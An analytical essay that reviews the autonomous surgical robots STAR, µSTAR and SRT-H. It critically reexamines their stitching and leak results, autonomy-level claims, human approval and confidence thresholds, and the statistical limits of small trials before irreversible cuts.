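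The advantage in consistency depends more on the choice of measure. Saeidi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the stitch spacing by its mean, reasoning that smaller distances naturally vary less. By this measure, STAR spaced its stitches much more evenly than surgeons using the da Vinci. In millimetres, however, the da Vinci spacing varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.65 mm against 0.80 mm for STAR. The surgeons also placed their stitches about half as far apart. A leak depends on the widest gap, and a gap one standard deviation above the mean was 3.9 mm for STAR and 2.2 mm for the da Vinci. STAR followed its 3 mm plan closely, which is an achievement, but these figures don't establish that its joins were tighter.

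The researchers also pumped a mixture of glycerin and water through the joins and recorded the flow with MRI. The flow was smoothest through STAR's join and most turbulent through the one sewn by hand with keyhole instruments. They showed only one representative join for each method, so the comparison is mainly an illustration.

The reported P values for stitch spacing, mostly below 0.0001, probably overstate the certainty. They come from comparing more than a hundred stitches in each group, but each group had only four or five joins, and stitches by the same surgeon in the same bowel tend to resemble one another.

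STAR took 23 minutes longer than the da Vinci on average. Planning and supervision took 19.7 minutes of each STAR operation, or roughly 50 seconds per stitch. Without them, STAR would have taken about 36 minutes, close to the da Vinci's 32. STAR's times were also far more predictable than those of the surgeons using keyhole instruments, which varied very widely around their average.

The 19.7 minutes include moving the camera back and forth, measuring the tissue and calculating plans, as well as getting the surgeon's approval. Saeidi and colleagues define supervision as small adjustments to the robot's position after a badly placed stitch, although elsewhere they also count approving plans. Choosing between two plans on a screen was probably a small part of the total, so a more accurate robot would save more time than one that worked without approval.

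### Four live pigs

A surgeon gained access to each pig's abdomen, cut through a loop of small bowel and hung the two ends from threads. So the surgeon made the permanent cut, as in 2016. The team attached the markers, and STAR stitched the ends together. The whole procedure took about four hours, including about one hour of stitching. The researchers followed the animals for a week, then removed the joined bowel and tested it.

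| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Minutes | Pressure at which the join leaked, psi | Change in weight, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 59.7 | 0.23 | +3.7 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 55.6 | 0.12 | +1.9 |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 65.7 | 1.2 (limit of the test) | −1.8 |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 67.0 | 1.2 (limit of the test) | −1.7 |
| Sewn by a surgeon | 21 | 9 | 25.6 | 1.2 (limit of the test) | +2.0 |

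STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly at the first attempt, and the surgeon placed 57% of 21. With so few stitches by the surgeon, all from one operation, a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

Saeidi and colleagues compare their robot's 83% with the 2016 version's 57.8%. But the 83% comes from artificial bowel, whereas the 2016 team tested STAR on real pig tissue, some of it alive. The newer robot's 66% is a fairer match, so the improvement was probably nearer 8 percentage points than 25. Keyhole surgery is harder than open surgery, however, so even a small gain deserves credit.

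The leak results are worse than the average suggests. The researchers stopped raising the pressure at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue for the microscope. The surgeon's one join and two of STAR's four reached that limit, while STAR's other two leaked at about a tenth and a fifth of it. The paper reports an average of 0.69 psi for STAR, but none of its joins leaked near that pressure, and the true average could be higher because the two strong joins weren't tested to failure. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making joins that don't leak, but the results don't support this, because two of STAR's four joins were weak and there was only one surgeon's join for comparison.

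The leaks also did not match the other measures. The first pig's join needed the fewest corrections but leaked early, while the third pig's needed the most and held. The join that leaked at the lowest pressure also had the fewest stitches, which suggests wide gaps between them, though one animal is not enough to confirm this. Both pigs with weak joins gained weight during the week, so the weakness had not made them visibly ill. The number of needle corrections may still be a fair measure of tissue damage, but in these animals it was a poor guide to whether the join was sound.

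Healing looked similar in all five animals. The researchers found no difference in tissue injury under the microscope and no significant difference in inflammatory cell counts. The bowel also stayed open. The widest rod that fitted through STAR's joins measured 85 to 95% of full width, compared with 90% for the control.

Publicity for the study overstated these results. Krieger said that STAR had operated on four animals and "produced significantly better results than humans", according to MassDevice's *Johns Hopkins-led team performs laparoscopic surgery without human help*. The results on artificial bowel support this claim on some measures, but the results in animals do not. A hospital summary of the work by Saeidi and colleagues says that STAR's stitching had a higher burst strength than manual stitching and so leaked less. But in the pigs, no STAR join withstood more pressure than the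 surgeon's, and two withstood much less.

STAR took 62 minutes on average and the surgeon 25.6. Of STAR's time, planning took 8.5 minutes, for an average of three plans, supervision took 10.2, and turning the tool safely took 1.1. Together these account for just over half of the difference. Most of the rest came from low speed limits, which the researchers had set to keep the tool from pressing on the abdominal wall or hitting tissue. Without planning or supervision, STAR would still have needed about 43 minutes.

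### More approval in live animals, and the claim of Level 3

The operator had more to do in the pigs than on artificial bowel, although the robot's planning software was the same. In the pigs, a person adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle. The team also offered fewer plan options, reduced the number of replanning steps and lowered the speed limits. Saeidi and colleagues explain that they wanted to keep the procedure safe and comply with animal-care rules, whereas they could accept more risk in tests on artificial bowel.

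This complicates the group's first claim about the robot's level of autonomy. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the keyhole study, claimed "a level of autonomy of 3 out of 5". The version published in *Science Robotics* six months later instead describes "enhanced autonomy" and no longer explicitly gives the robot a number, though it still mentions a bowel join as an example of what a Level 3 robot does on Haidegger's scale.

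The Level 3 claim is sound for the work on artificial bowel. STAR worked out two plans and a human chose one, which almost exactly matches the definition of Level 3 by Yang and colleagues. Their definition doesn't forbid further approvals, so the pig operations could technically meet it too. But they also expected a Level 3 surgical robot to do its task without close oversight, and the pig operations were overseen very closely because a person had to approve every puncture.

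The preprint's own argument makes the grade harder to defend for the pig operations. Saeidi and colleagues place the 2016 robot at Level 2 and contrast the new robot with that "step-by-step" method. But an operator who approves each needle placement also works step by step, so by this standard the pig operations fall somewhere between Levels 2 and 3.

Haidegger's version of Level 3 fits better, because it has a human supervising all the robot's actions. The scale by Lee and colleagues gives an odder result, because it ranks a robot that offers one plan above one that offers several. For the operations on pigs, the team had cut the number of plans STAR offered, presumably from two to one. That moves STAR towards Level 4 on this criterion, even though the human had gained control. STAR could not have reached Level 4 overall, because it needed help with a third of its stitches.

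The grade of 3 is therefore fair for the software's work on the bench, but too high for the way the team used the robot in an animal. Later descriptions often omit this difference. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review, lists STAR under Level 3 as a robot that works independently once a human approves the plan. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* says it needs no human intervention or manual guidance. In the pigs, a human approved the needle for each of the 86 stitches and corrected the robot 29 times.

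### Human checks in place of missing sensors

In the pig experiments, the operator's approvals covered things that STAR could not measure. For example, before the needle fired, the operator had to confirm on the screen that both layers of bowel were in the jaw. Saeidi and colleagues expected a sensor at the tip of the tool to eventually take over this check.

A force sensor in the 2016 version measured how hard the needle was pushing, but in keyhole surgery, pressure from the abdominal wall made that measurement unreliable. The researchers compensated by running the robot slowly and having an operator watch it closely. They planned to add a touch or proximity sensor near the tip, which would also measure how tightly the robot pulled the thread.

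| What STAR could not detect | What a person did instead |
|---|---|
| Whether both layers were in the jaw | Checked the screen and approved the needle |
| Whether a stitch had failed | Watched the result and ordered a repeat |
| Whether the tool had bent or was misaligned | Adjusted its position before the first stitch and after bad ones |
| Where the bowel's corners were, without markers | Attached glowing markers before the stitching |

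How well a person can make this kind of check depends on what they can see. The cameras gave STAR a three-dimensional model of the tissue, but the operator supervised from a two-dimensional picture. Saeidi and colleagues considered this sufficient because the robot did the measuring and planning. That is reasonable for following the general progress of the operation, but less convincing for the check before the needle goes in, when the operator must judge whether one thin layer lies in front of another and depth would help.

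The needle also has to fire within about the first 0.6 seconds of the pause to finish while the bowel is still. A person can hardly inspect two layers of tissue and respond in that time, so the operator most likely inspected the jaw during the preceding breath, while the tissue was still moving, and approved a stitch that the robot then timed. That inspection would have been too early to detect a layer that slipped out afterward.

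The published counts don't show how much these approvals helped, because they don't separate needles that the operator declined to fire from stitches that the robot had to repeat. Many refusals would have shown that the check prevented punctures in the wrong place. Almost none would have suggested either that the robot reliably closed its jaw on both layers or that the operator was approving without looking carefully.

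The researchers began work on eliminating the markers, which are hard to get approved for long-term use in patients. They trained two linked neural networks to outline the bowel and find its four corners in an ordinary camera image. On test images, the networks located the corners to within about 2.6 pixels, well below the allowed error of 11.3. But the 25 training images and 25 test images came alternately from one 45-second video of the same artificial bowel, so almost every test image closely resembled a training image. The result is no evidence that the method would work in an animal, where blood and other loops of bowel would be in view.

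### What the group did next

Two years later, members of the group put sensors at the tip of the tool, as they had planned, though for blood vessels instead of bowel. In *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis*, Haworth, Biswas and colleagues (2024) describe a smaller system called µSTAR. Some of the vessels surgeons need to join are only a millimetre wide. They argue that the original STAR could not do this work because its cameras were too coarse and it updated its plan only after movements of millimetres.

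µSTAR carries an optical fibre and a tiny camera beside the needle. The fibre sends light into whatever lies below it and records how strongly each depth reflects. The robot begins above the vessel and stores one millimetre of this signal as a template, T. It then moves towards the end of the vessel and compares each new signal, S, with the template. If the strongest reflection is below a set threshold, there is only air below the fibre. Otherwise the software scales both signals to the same maximum and slides the template along the new one, calculating the average mismatch at each position i:

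mismatch(i) = √[ (1/N) × Σ (T_j − S_(i+j−1))² ]

The sum runs over all N points in the template. If the smallest mismatch is below a second threshold, the robot is still above tissue; otherwise, it has reached the metal holder inside the vessel. Either air or metal marks the edge, and the robot measures its stitch position from there. It also sews through the two vessels one after the other, so it never has to confirm that two layers are in the jaw at once.

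After each stitch, a neural network compares camera images from before and after to judge whether the needle missed the tissue. If so, the robot tries again. Haworth and colleagues trained the network on 540 pairs of images, about a quarter of which showed a miss. The check lets the robot redo a missed stitch but can't undo a puncture, so it replaces the person who checks the result more than the person who approves the stitch beforehand.

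In tests on vessels removed from the body, µSTAR completed 90% of its stitches without human intervention, and its joins were comparable with those of experienced surgeons. The user has to position the tool by hand if three scans fail to find an edge, and also has to step in if the robot reports an edge in the wrong place. The robot can detect the first problem but not the second, so someone still has to watch. The 90% is not directly comparable with STAR's 66%, because a vessel held in a motorised clamp doesn't move with breathing.

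The group also moved from stitching to cutting, which is harder to undo. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) lists two 2019 studies in which researchers used STAR to cut into pig tongues under near-infrared guidance. It also lists a 2025 study by Kam, a co-author on the bowel and vessel papers, in which a robot adjusted its cutting speed as it tracked the tissue. The cuts were mainly surface incisions, and none of the three studies removed a complete tumour. Members of the group have since built a version of STAR that requests help when its confidence is low, and SRT-H, which clips and cuts without requesting help.

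Spinal Surgery News' *Robot performs 1st realistic surgery without human help* (2025), part of the publicity for SRT-H, lists the limits of its predecessor, STAR, as specially marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a rigid, predetermined plan. The first two are accurate, but the third is unfair because STAR made its plan during the operation and proposed a new one when the bowel moved. The article also calls the 2022 operation the first autonomous robotic surgery on a live animal, although the STAR group had operated on four live pigs in 2016.

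Neither version of STAR became a product. Kim said in 2016 that some or all of the technology could be in clinical use within two years, given the right partner. He founded Activ Surgical, which grew out of that work, but by 2022 he had left and the company was focusing on software that assists surgeons, according to MassDevice. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery* that his newer robots had so far worked only on tissue from a butcher's shop, and that studies in live animals would come next.

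*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still calls the four-pig study the most advanced preclinical example of an autonomous surgical robot, a description that is becoming dated. In September 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reported tests of a learned policy that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation to perform, and could take back control at any moment. In three of four rabbits, the robot went from its first approach to the final electrically heated cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped it before the policy could act. A keypress for each phase gives the surgeon much coarser control than STAR's approval of each needle, and here the phases included an irreversible cut.

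## A robot that asks only when it is unsure

When STAR operated on live pigs, a person approved every stitch before the robot placed it, although the robot placed about two-thirds of its stitches correctly on the first attempt. If STAR could predict which stitches were likely to go wrong, it could ask for approval only for those and place the rest by itself.

Members of the STAR group tested this idea on the vaginal cuff, the open end of the vagina that a surgeon sews shut after removing the uterus in a hysterectomy. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that one in nine American women has a hysterectomy. A badly sewn cuff can become infected or come apart.

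### How STAR decided when to ask

Michael Kam, Hamed Saeidi and three co-authors published the first results from tests on synthetic tissue in 2021. STAR predicted whether it could place a stitch successfully by itself. When its confidence was high, it placed the stitch. Otherwise it asked the operator, who could adjust the position of the stitch.

Many of the robot's failures had a cause visible to a camera. The planner chose a position for each stitch but not an angle for the tool, and it ignored collisions between the tool and the tissue. As the stitches pull the cuff closed, its edges change direction, so a tool held at a fixed angle no longer fits over them everywhere.

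The group's 2023 planner shows how software can turn such a misfit into a number. A depth camera records the tissue as a cloud of points. The software places a model of the tool tip, a box measuring 10 by 3 by 5 mm, at the planned stitch. Points within 2.5 mm of the centre, measured across the jaw, would fit inside it, and points further out would be in the tool's way. While the cuff is open, the score is:

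J = W(in the jaw) − W(in the way on one side) − W(in the way on the other side)

Each W is a sum of weights. A point in the jaw has a weight of 2.5, and a point in the way has a weight equal to its distance in millimetres beyond the jaw's limit. The software then divides each weight by a figure that grows with depth, so deeper points count less. Suppose ten points lie in the jaw and five lie 2 mm beyond it on one side, all at the same depth. If we leave out the depth factor, which is the same for every point, J is 10 × 2.5 − 5 × 2 = 15.

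When a stitch position is within 5 mm of the line along which the cuff closes, the software multiplies the penalty on one side by five and ignores the other side. The same ten and five points then score either −25 or +25, depending on which side the obstruction is on. This keeps the opposite edge of the cuff from distorting the score, but a real obstruction on the ignored side then has no effect.

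Kam and colleagues used J to choose the best position and angle, not to decide when to ask. A designer could use a similar score to decide when to ask, but J is not a probability, so someone would first have to place many test stitches and record how often the robot failed at each score.

A score of this kind also depends on image quality. The camera in the 2023 tests sat 45 cm from the tissue and recorded about 11 points across the cuff's 5 mm edge. Kam and colleagues estimate that the edge of small bowel, which is less than 2 mm thick, would yield 60% fewer points. The robot's estimate would therefore be least reliable on thin tissue, where it has the least room for error.

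### How well the robot predicted its own failures

| Result of the 2021 tests | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions of whether the robot would succeed alone | 94.74% |
| Stitches in which a human intervened | 25% |
| Stitches placed correctly by the robot alone | 85.4% |
| Stitches placed correctly with human help when the robot asked | 98.1% |

The 25% was 13 of 52 stitches, and 98.1% matches 51 of 52. No whole number out of 52 gives 85.4% or 94.74%, so those two figures must come from other sets of stitches. The 2023 paper describes the 13 stitches as failed placements in one place and as stitches that needed manual repositioning in another. The second description fits the earlier results better, because if all 13 had failed, the robot's accuracy on its own would have been 75%, not 85.4%.

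The prediction accuracy of 94.74% is less impressive than it sounds, because a robot that always predicted success would have been right 85.4% of the time without detecting a single failure. STAR's predictions were clearly better than that, but the percentage doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms.

As a rough estimate, STAR working alone would have misplaced about eight of the 52 stitches, assuming an error rate of 14.6%. A human intervened in 13, so at least five of the interventions were probably unnecessary. With help, only one of the 52 was misplaced, so the robot misplaced at most one of the 39 stitches it made without help. That is a good result, but with so few stitches, the true rate of unnoticed failures could be as high as 12%.

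The team also compared STAR with one experienced surgeon. STAR's stitches were 1.6 times as consistent as the surgeon's in spacing and 1.8 times as consistent in distance from the edge. These results are for the robot and its operator together, because the operator had repositioned a quarter of the stitches.

### Needless questions and confident mistakes

A rule for asking can go wrong in two ways. The robot can ask about a stitch it would have placed correctly, which is a needless question, or it can place a stitch wrongly without asking, which is a confident mistake.

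A needless question usually takes some time and a little of the operator's attention. The harm from a confident mistake depends on the step, and is far greater for a wrongly divided bile duct than for a misplaced stitch. A designer should therefore accept many needless questions before an irreversible step to avoid one confident mistake.

How many depends on the two costs. Let c be the robot's estimated chance of success, q the cost of a question and H the harm of a mistake. If the human can always put things right when asked, asking is worthwhile when (1 − c) × H is greater than q, or:

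c < 1 − q / H

If making a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is below 0.90. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.999.

### Moving the threshold

A hypothetical robot attempts 1,000 stitches and, like STAR in 2021, would misplace 14.6% of them if it never asked. Its confidence scores are reasonably reliable, so it fails less often when it is more confident.

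| Robot's confidence | Stitches | Would fail without help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or higher | 500 | 5 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 250 | 15 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 130 | 26 |
| Below 0.70 | 120 | 100 |

The next table shows what happens at different thresholds if the human corrects every stitch the robot asks about. The last three columns give the total penalty, counting each question as 1 and each mistake as 10, 50 or 1,000.

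| Robot asks when confidence is below | Questions | Needless questions | Confident mistakes | Cost if H = 10 | Cost if H = 50 | Cost if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 120 | 20 | 46 | 580 | 2,420 | 46,120 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 124 | 20 | 450 | 1,250 | 20,250 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 359 | 5 | 550 | 750 | 5,500 |
| Always | 1,000 | 854 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 prevents 15 confident mistakes but adds 235 needless questions. The extra questions are worthwhile when a mistake would do moderate harm, but not for a stitch that is easily repeated. For steps where a mistake would do the most harm, the robot should ask every time, which is ordinary step approval.

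In principle, a robot could skip the question before a step where an error would be very harmful if its confidence were above 0.999. But a developer would need about 3,000 such steps without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the 2021 study had 52 stitches. Because it is so hard to prove that the confidence score is right, there is a strong argument for always asking before cuts like dividing a duct, even if the score is very good.

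The example assumes that the operator never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the operator corrects 90% of the bad stitches the robot asks about when the threshold is 0.90, but only 80% when it is 0.98, because twice as many questions make them less careful. At 0.90, 20 confident mistakes and about 13 missed corrections leave 33 misplaced stitches. At 0.98, 5 confident mistakes and about 28 missed corrections also leave 33. Raising the threshold would then double the number of questions without reducing the number of misplaced stitches.

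A threshold also can't catch an error that doesn't lower the score. A score based on the surface of the tissue may be high even when the tool has bent or the second layer of tissue has slipped out of the jaw. A robot that mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct could still give its clip placement a high score. Such errors end up among the most confident steps, so the robot would ask about them only if it had to ask about every step. Even then, the person who answers may see the same misleading picture.

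### Fewer doubtful stitches, but approval for every step

In 2023 the group tried to make doubtful stitches rarer by having the planner search for the position and angle with the highest J. To test it, the researchers moved STAR's tool to planned positions on dry synthetic tissue without firing the needle, and checked whether the edge of the cuff fitted into the jaw. They used cuffs with zero, two, four and six stitches. The edge fitted at 35 of 36 positions (97%) with the new planner, compared with 66% with the old one.

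STAR then sewed four complete cuffs in wet synthetic tissue. It placed 97.7% of the stitches without manual repositioning, up from 75% in 2021. Only one stitch needed repositioning, because the edge of the tissue had folded over and the needle could not have gone in correctly without help. A fold is visible on the surface, so a robot that monitored its own confidence would have had a fair chance of asking about it.

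STAR placed 97.7% of its stitches without repositioning, but the operator still had to approve each step of every stitch: approaching the tissue, firing the needle and tightening the thread. Only one stitch needed repositioning, which implies a total of 43 or 44 stitches and about 130 approvals. Kam and colleagues were right to be careful with a new system, but a person who is asked 130 times and finds one problem has little reason to keep looking closely. On these numbers, the improved robot was a much better candidate for asking only when unsure than the 2021 version.

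The 2023 system also had a rule for detecting when its plan was out of date. Software followed six landmarks on the cuff and called for a new plan when they had moved by more than 5 mm on average since the previous measurement:

D = (1/6) × Σ |new position − previous position| > 5 mm

Averaging makes the rule less sensitive to movement in one place. If five landmarks stay still, the sixth has to move more than 30 mm to trigger a new plan, and the cuff is only 50 mm wide. The rule can also miss slow movement, because a shift of 4 mm after every stitch never exceeds the limit. The bowel version of STAR avoided both problems by checking each marker separately against the image taken when the plan began.

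The software also paused if a component, such as the tracker or the motion controller, reported an error. This helps detect broken components, but the robot can misplace a stitch without triggering a software error.

### Cutting, newer systems and living tissue

The group applied confidence to cutting first and to stitching later. In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), STAR and a human operator shared control while cutting along a flat pattern partly covered by blood. Blood over the line is a favourable case for this approach, because the robot can detect that part of the pattern is missing. Detecting that a clearly visible line is in the wrong place is much harder.

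Some newer systems use confidence to judge what the surgeon wants. The system in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a neural network to recognise the operator's current gesture and predict the next movement. A controller then adjusts the robot's actions to match that intention. This could make teleoperated stitching easier, but it does not protect against a surgeon's own mistake, because a correct prediction would also help a surgeon who is about to stitch or cut the wrong structure.

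Xiang and colleagues' software, which judges the critical view of safety and was tested on recorded operations, is closer to a robot that asks. Nearly half of its confirmations were still wrong at the stricter threshold, because raising the threshold makes the remaining answers more reliable only if the score separates good cases from bad ones.

Both cuff studies used synthetic tissue. In the 2023 study, a printed ring held the cuff still, so the robot did not have to handle movement from breathing. The camera was also much further from the tissue than STAR's cameras, which measured bowel from 5 to 8 cm away inside the abdomen. The results are good evidence that a robot can recognise a poor fit between its tool and the tissue, but weak evidence about how often it would be confidently wrong in a patient.

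Simpler checks have been used in living animals. Saeidi and colleagues say the STAR that operated on pigs could detect tool failures as well as warn of collisions, but a person still had to catch many bad stitches. They suggest that a future version could detect and repeat a missed stitch by itself, which µSTAR has since done on vessels removed from the body.

A joint limit also worked in a living animal, stopping the robot before it did any harm in one of the rabbit appendix operations. But the limit responded to the arm's position, so it would not have stopped a robot that could easily reach the wrong tissue.

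## SRT-H: a robot that clips and cuts without asking

STAR needed and requested a person's help with a quarter of its stitches on the vaginal cuff. SRT-H, which members of the same group published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, has no rule for requesting help, although it makes irreversible cuts. It clips and cuts the artery and the duct that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that it did this on eight pig gallbladders outside the body without human intervention.

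SRT-H's developers call the result "step-level autonomy", where a step is a whole phase of an operation, here made up of 17 smaller tasks. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, whose laboratory built the robot, explained that gallbladder surgery has three large parts: separating the gallbladder from the liver, clipping and cutting, and taking the gallbladder out. SRT-H did the clipping and cutting. ZME Science nevertheless wrote that it had removed gallbladders, and quoted Krieger calling the work "really a full procedure".

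### One network gives instructions, another moves the arms

SRT-H stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. It controls a da Vinci robot, with two neural networks in place of the surgeon at the console. The high-level policy chooses what to do next and expresses it as a short instruction in English. The low-level policy turns the instruction into movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a technical summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes the cycle:

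1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the operating area.
2. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself. It also produces a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", chosen from 18 kinds of movement.
3. The software passes on the corrective instruction if the flag is yes and the task instruction if it is no.
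4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.
5. The robot carries out the movement in chunks of about 30 time steps when it grips and about 20 when it clips or cuts, so it responds to new images sooner near the tubes.

The supervising surgeon can follow these instructions and correct them aloud. Krieger told Courthouse News that the surgeon can "read or listen to what the robot wants to perform". A spoken "move the left gripper closer to me" has the same form as the high-level policy's corrections, so the low-level policy can act on it. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), says that such interruptions should ideally become training data.

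The surgeon can therefore stop the robot, steer it and hear a running commentary, but does not approve each step. The robot will cut if the surgeon hears the instruction to cut and says nothing.

### Training on staged mistakes

The team recorded about 17 hours of people operating the robot on 34 pig gallbladders. Annotators divided the recordings into labelled sequences, roughly 16,000 according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* and about 18,000 according to the project's page. By either count, the average sequence lasts less than four seconds.

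In some demonstrations, the task goes normally. In others, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example with a missed grip or misaligned grippers, and then showed how to recover. The team set the correction flag to "no" for the normal recordings and "yes" for the recoveries, so the networks learned when and how to correct. Krieger told Science Friday that the hardest part was getting the right data, which meant guessing how the robot might fail and adding those failures by hand. Some recordings began with the clipper or cutter slightly off target.

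This is a good way to teach a robot to retry, but it covers only failures that someone foresaw and could stage. An operator can demonstrate how to reposition a misaligned cutter, but not how to recover after cutting the common bile duct, because the robot's instruments can't rejoin it.

The developers write that they want systems to handle "small, non-critical mistakes", and the three recoveries they filmed fit that description, since the robot could still try again each time. In the first, the clip applier was heading for both tubes at once, and a new instruction redirected it to a single tube. In another, the clip applier overshot its target, and in the third, the gripper missed the gallbladder.

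### The 17 tasks

Krieger describes three plastic clips on the artery, three on the bile duct and a cut between the clips on each. With the initial grip on the gallbladder, this makes nine tasks. The other eight are probably withdrawals of the tool, one after each clip and each cut. The table assumes this, and that the robot finishes one tube before starting the other.

| Task | What the robot does | Can a later step undo it? |
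|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grips the gallbladder | Yes, if the grip is light and short |
| 2, 4, 6 | Places three clips on the first tube | Often, if someone notices at once |
| 3, 5, 7 | Withdraws the clip applier after each clip | Nothing to undo |
| 8 | **Cuts the first tube** | **No** |
| 9 | Withdraws the cutter | Nothing to undo |
| 10, 12, 14 | Places three clips on the second tube | Often, if someone notices at once |
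| 11, 13, 15 | Withdraws the clip applier after each clip | Nothing to undo |
| 16 | **Cuts the second tube** | **No** |
| 17 | Withdraws the cutter | Nothing to undo |

Only two of the 17 tasks, the cuts, are clearly irreversible. Placing the six clips is partly reversible. No task in this sequence removes a clip, so a person would have to take off a bad one.

The robot also can't load its own clips or change its own tools. It pauses automatically while a person does this, which is normally a surgical nurse's job. Someone had to be beside the robot throughout, so "without human intervention" means only that nobody corrected its movements or decisions.

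### Results on eight gallbladders

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. When it ran into a problem, it corrected itself and carried on, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. In a separate demonstration, the team used red dye to imitate blood, which was not in the training data, and the robot still performed well.

The high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right correction flag 95% of the time and the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds, a 5% error rate would mean about one wrong flag a minute. All eight operations succeeded, so most of the errors must have been harmless or short-lived. Some may only have been disagreements about exactly when one task ended and the next began. A wrong corrective instruction also lasts only until the next decision,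 which can reverse a wrong gripper movement but can't undo a cut.

*SRT-H* lists four reduced versions that the team built to find out which parts of the design mattered:

- one without corrective instructions
- one without the wrist cameras
- one without an extra round of training on corrections that people gave while the robot was running
- one without the two-level structure, so that a single policy did everything

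The team compared the versions' success rates, speed and ability to recover, and concluded that the two-level design improves recovery from bad positions. None of the versions paused for approval, so the comparison doesn't measure the drawbacks of a pause or what it would prevent.

Kim's team also compared the robot with one expert surgeon in a small test. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran it slowly on purpose so that someone could intervene. For this test, the team altered the robot's instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue afterwards. The comparison therefore measured only how the tools moved, not whether the clips held or the cuts were in the right place. Krieger called it an early indication that the robot is getting "on par" with an expert,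 which is a generous reading of a test against one person.

### What eight successes in eight can show

Ji Woong Kim, the lead author, told The Robot Report that the work shows AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". The perfect score is limited evidence for this, because a fairly unreliable robot can also succeed eight times in a row.

If the robot succeeds with probability p on each gallbladder, independently of the others, the chance of eight successes is p⁸. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes a success rate so low that this chance would be under 2.5%. The lowest rate that remains is found by solving:

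p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63

The interval therefore runs from 63% to 100%, so the robot's true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than a third of gallbladders.

| True success rate | Chance of eight successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 63% | 2.5% |

A robot that failed on one gallbladder in ten would still have had a 43% chance of a perfect score.

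Counting tasks instead of operations gives a higher success rate. The eight operations comprised 136 tasks, 17 in each, and if all of them were independent, the lower limit for the success rate on a single task would be 97.3%. But at that rate, the chance of completing all 17 tasks in an operation is again 63%, because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. Even at 99% per task, the robot would complete only 84% of operations. The evidence for the irreversible tasks alone is 16 successful cuts, which by the same calculation is compatible with a failure rate of up to 21% per cut.

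More trials would narrow the interval slowly. The robot would need about 370 successes in a row to raise the lower limit to 99%, and about 3,700 to raise it to 99.9%. By a common estimate, surgeons injure a bile duct in about one in 1,000 gallbladder removals, so a claim of equal safety would require closer to the larger number.

The calculation also assumes that the eight gallbladders are typical of those the robot would later operate on. The eight came from butchers, and Krieger spoke of variation "even between healthy pigs". Surgeons mostly remove diseased gallbladders, and inflammation makes the anatomy harder to expose. Testing more healthy pig gallbladders would therefore not show how often the robot fails on inflamed human ones.

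Eight successes are still an achievement. A year earlier, the group's robot had performed three basic tasks that took a few seconds each, and Krieger said the team had not expected to get through the study without intervening. The results show that the method can work on this tissue, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Between a perception error and the cut

If the software mistakes another tube for its target, several of SRT-H's features might prevent the cut, but none was designed for this error.

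The high-level policy makes a new decision every three seconds, which helps when an error is brief. But if the anatomy is misleading, the next five images will be misleading too. The correction flag comes from the same network and images as the task instruction, so it is a poor independent check. It probably works best when a tool is visibly out of place, as in most of the staged mistakes, but a cutter perfectly aligned with the wrong duct looks like a success.

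The wording of the instructions may add to the problem. The annotators' label "left tube" gives a position in the image rather than an anatomical name. This works as long as exactly two tubes are in view and a person has already exposed them. A surgeon who hears that the robot will cut the left tube learns where it will cut, but gets no evidence that the tube is the cystic duct. Surgeons try to identify the duct using the critical view of safety before they place any clips, and nothing in SRT-H's published design performs an equivalent check.

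The remaining safeguard is the surgeon, who can stop the robot or take over at any time. To prevent a wrong cut, the surgeon has to notice the error and react while the cutter is approaching, probably within seconds. Running the robot slowly makes this easier. But after several operations without a mistake, the surgeon has little reason to expect one and may watch less closely.

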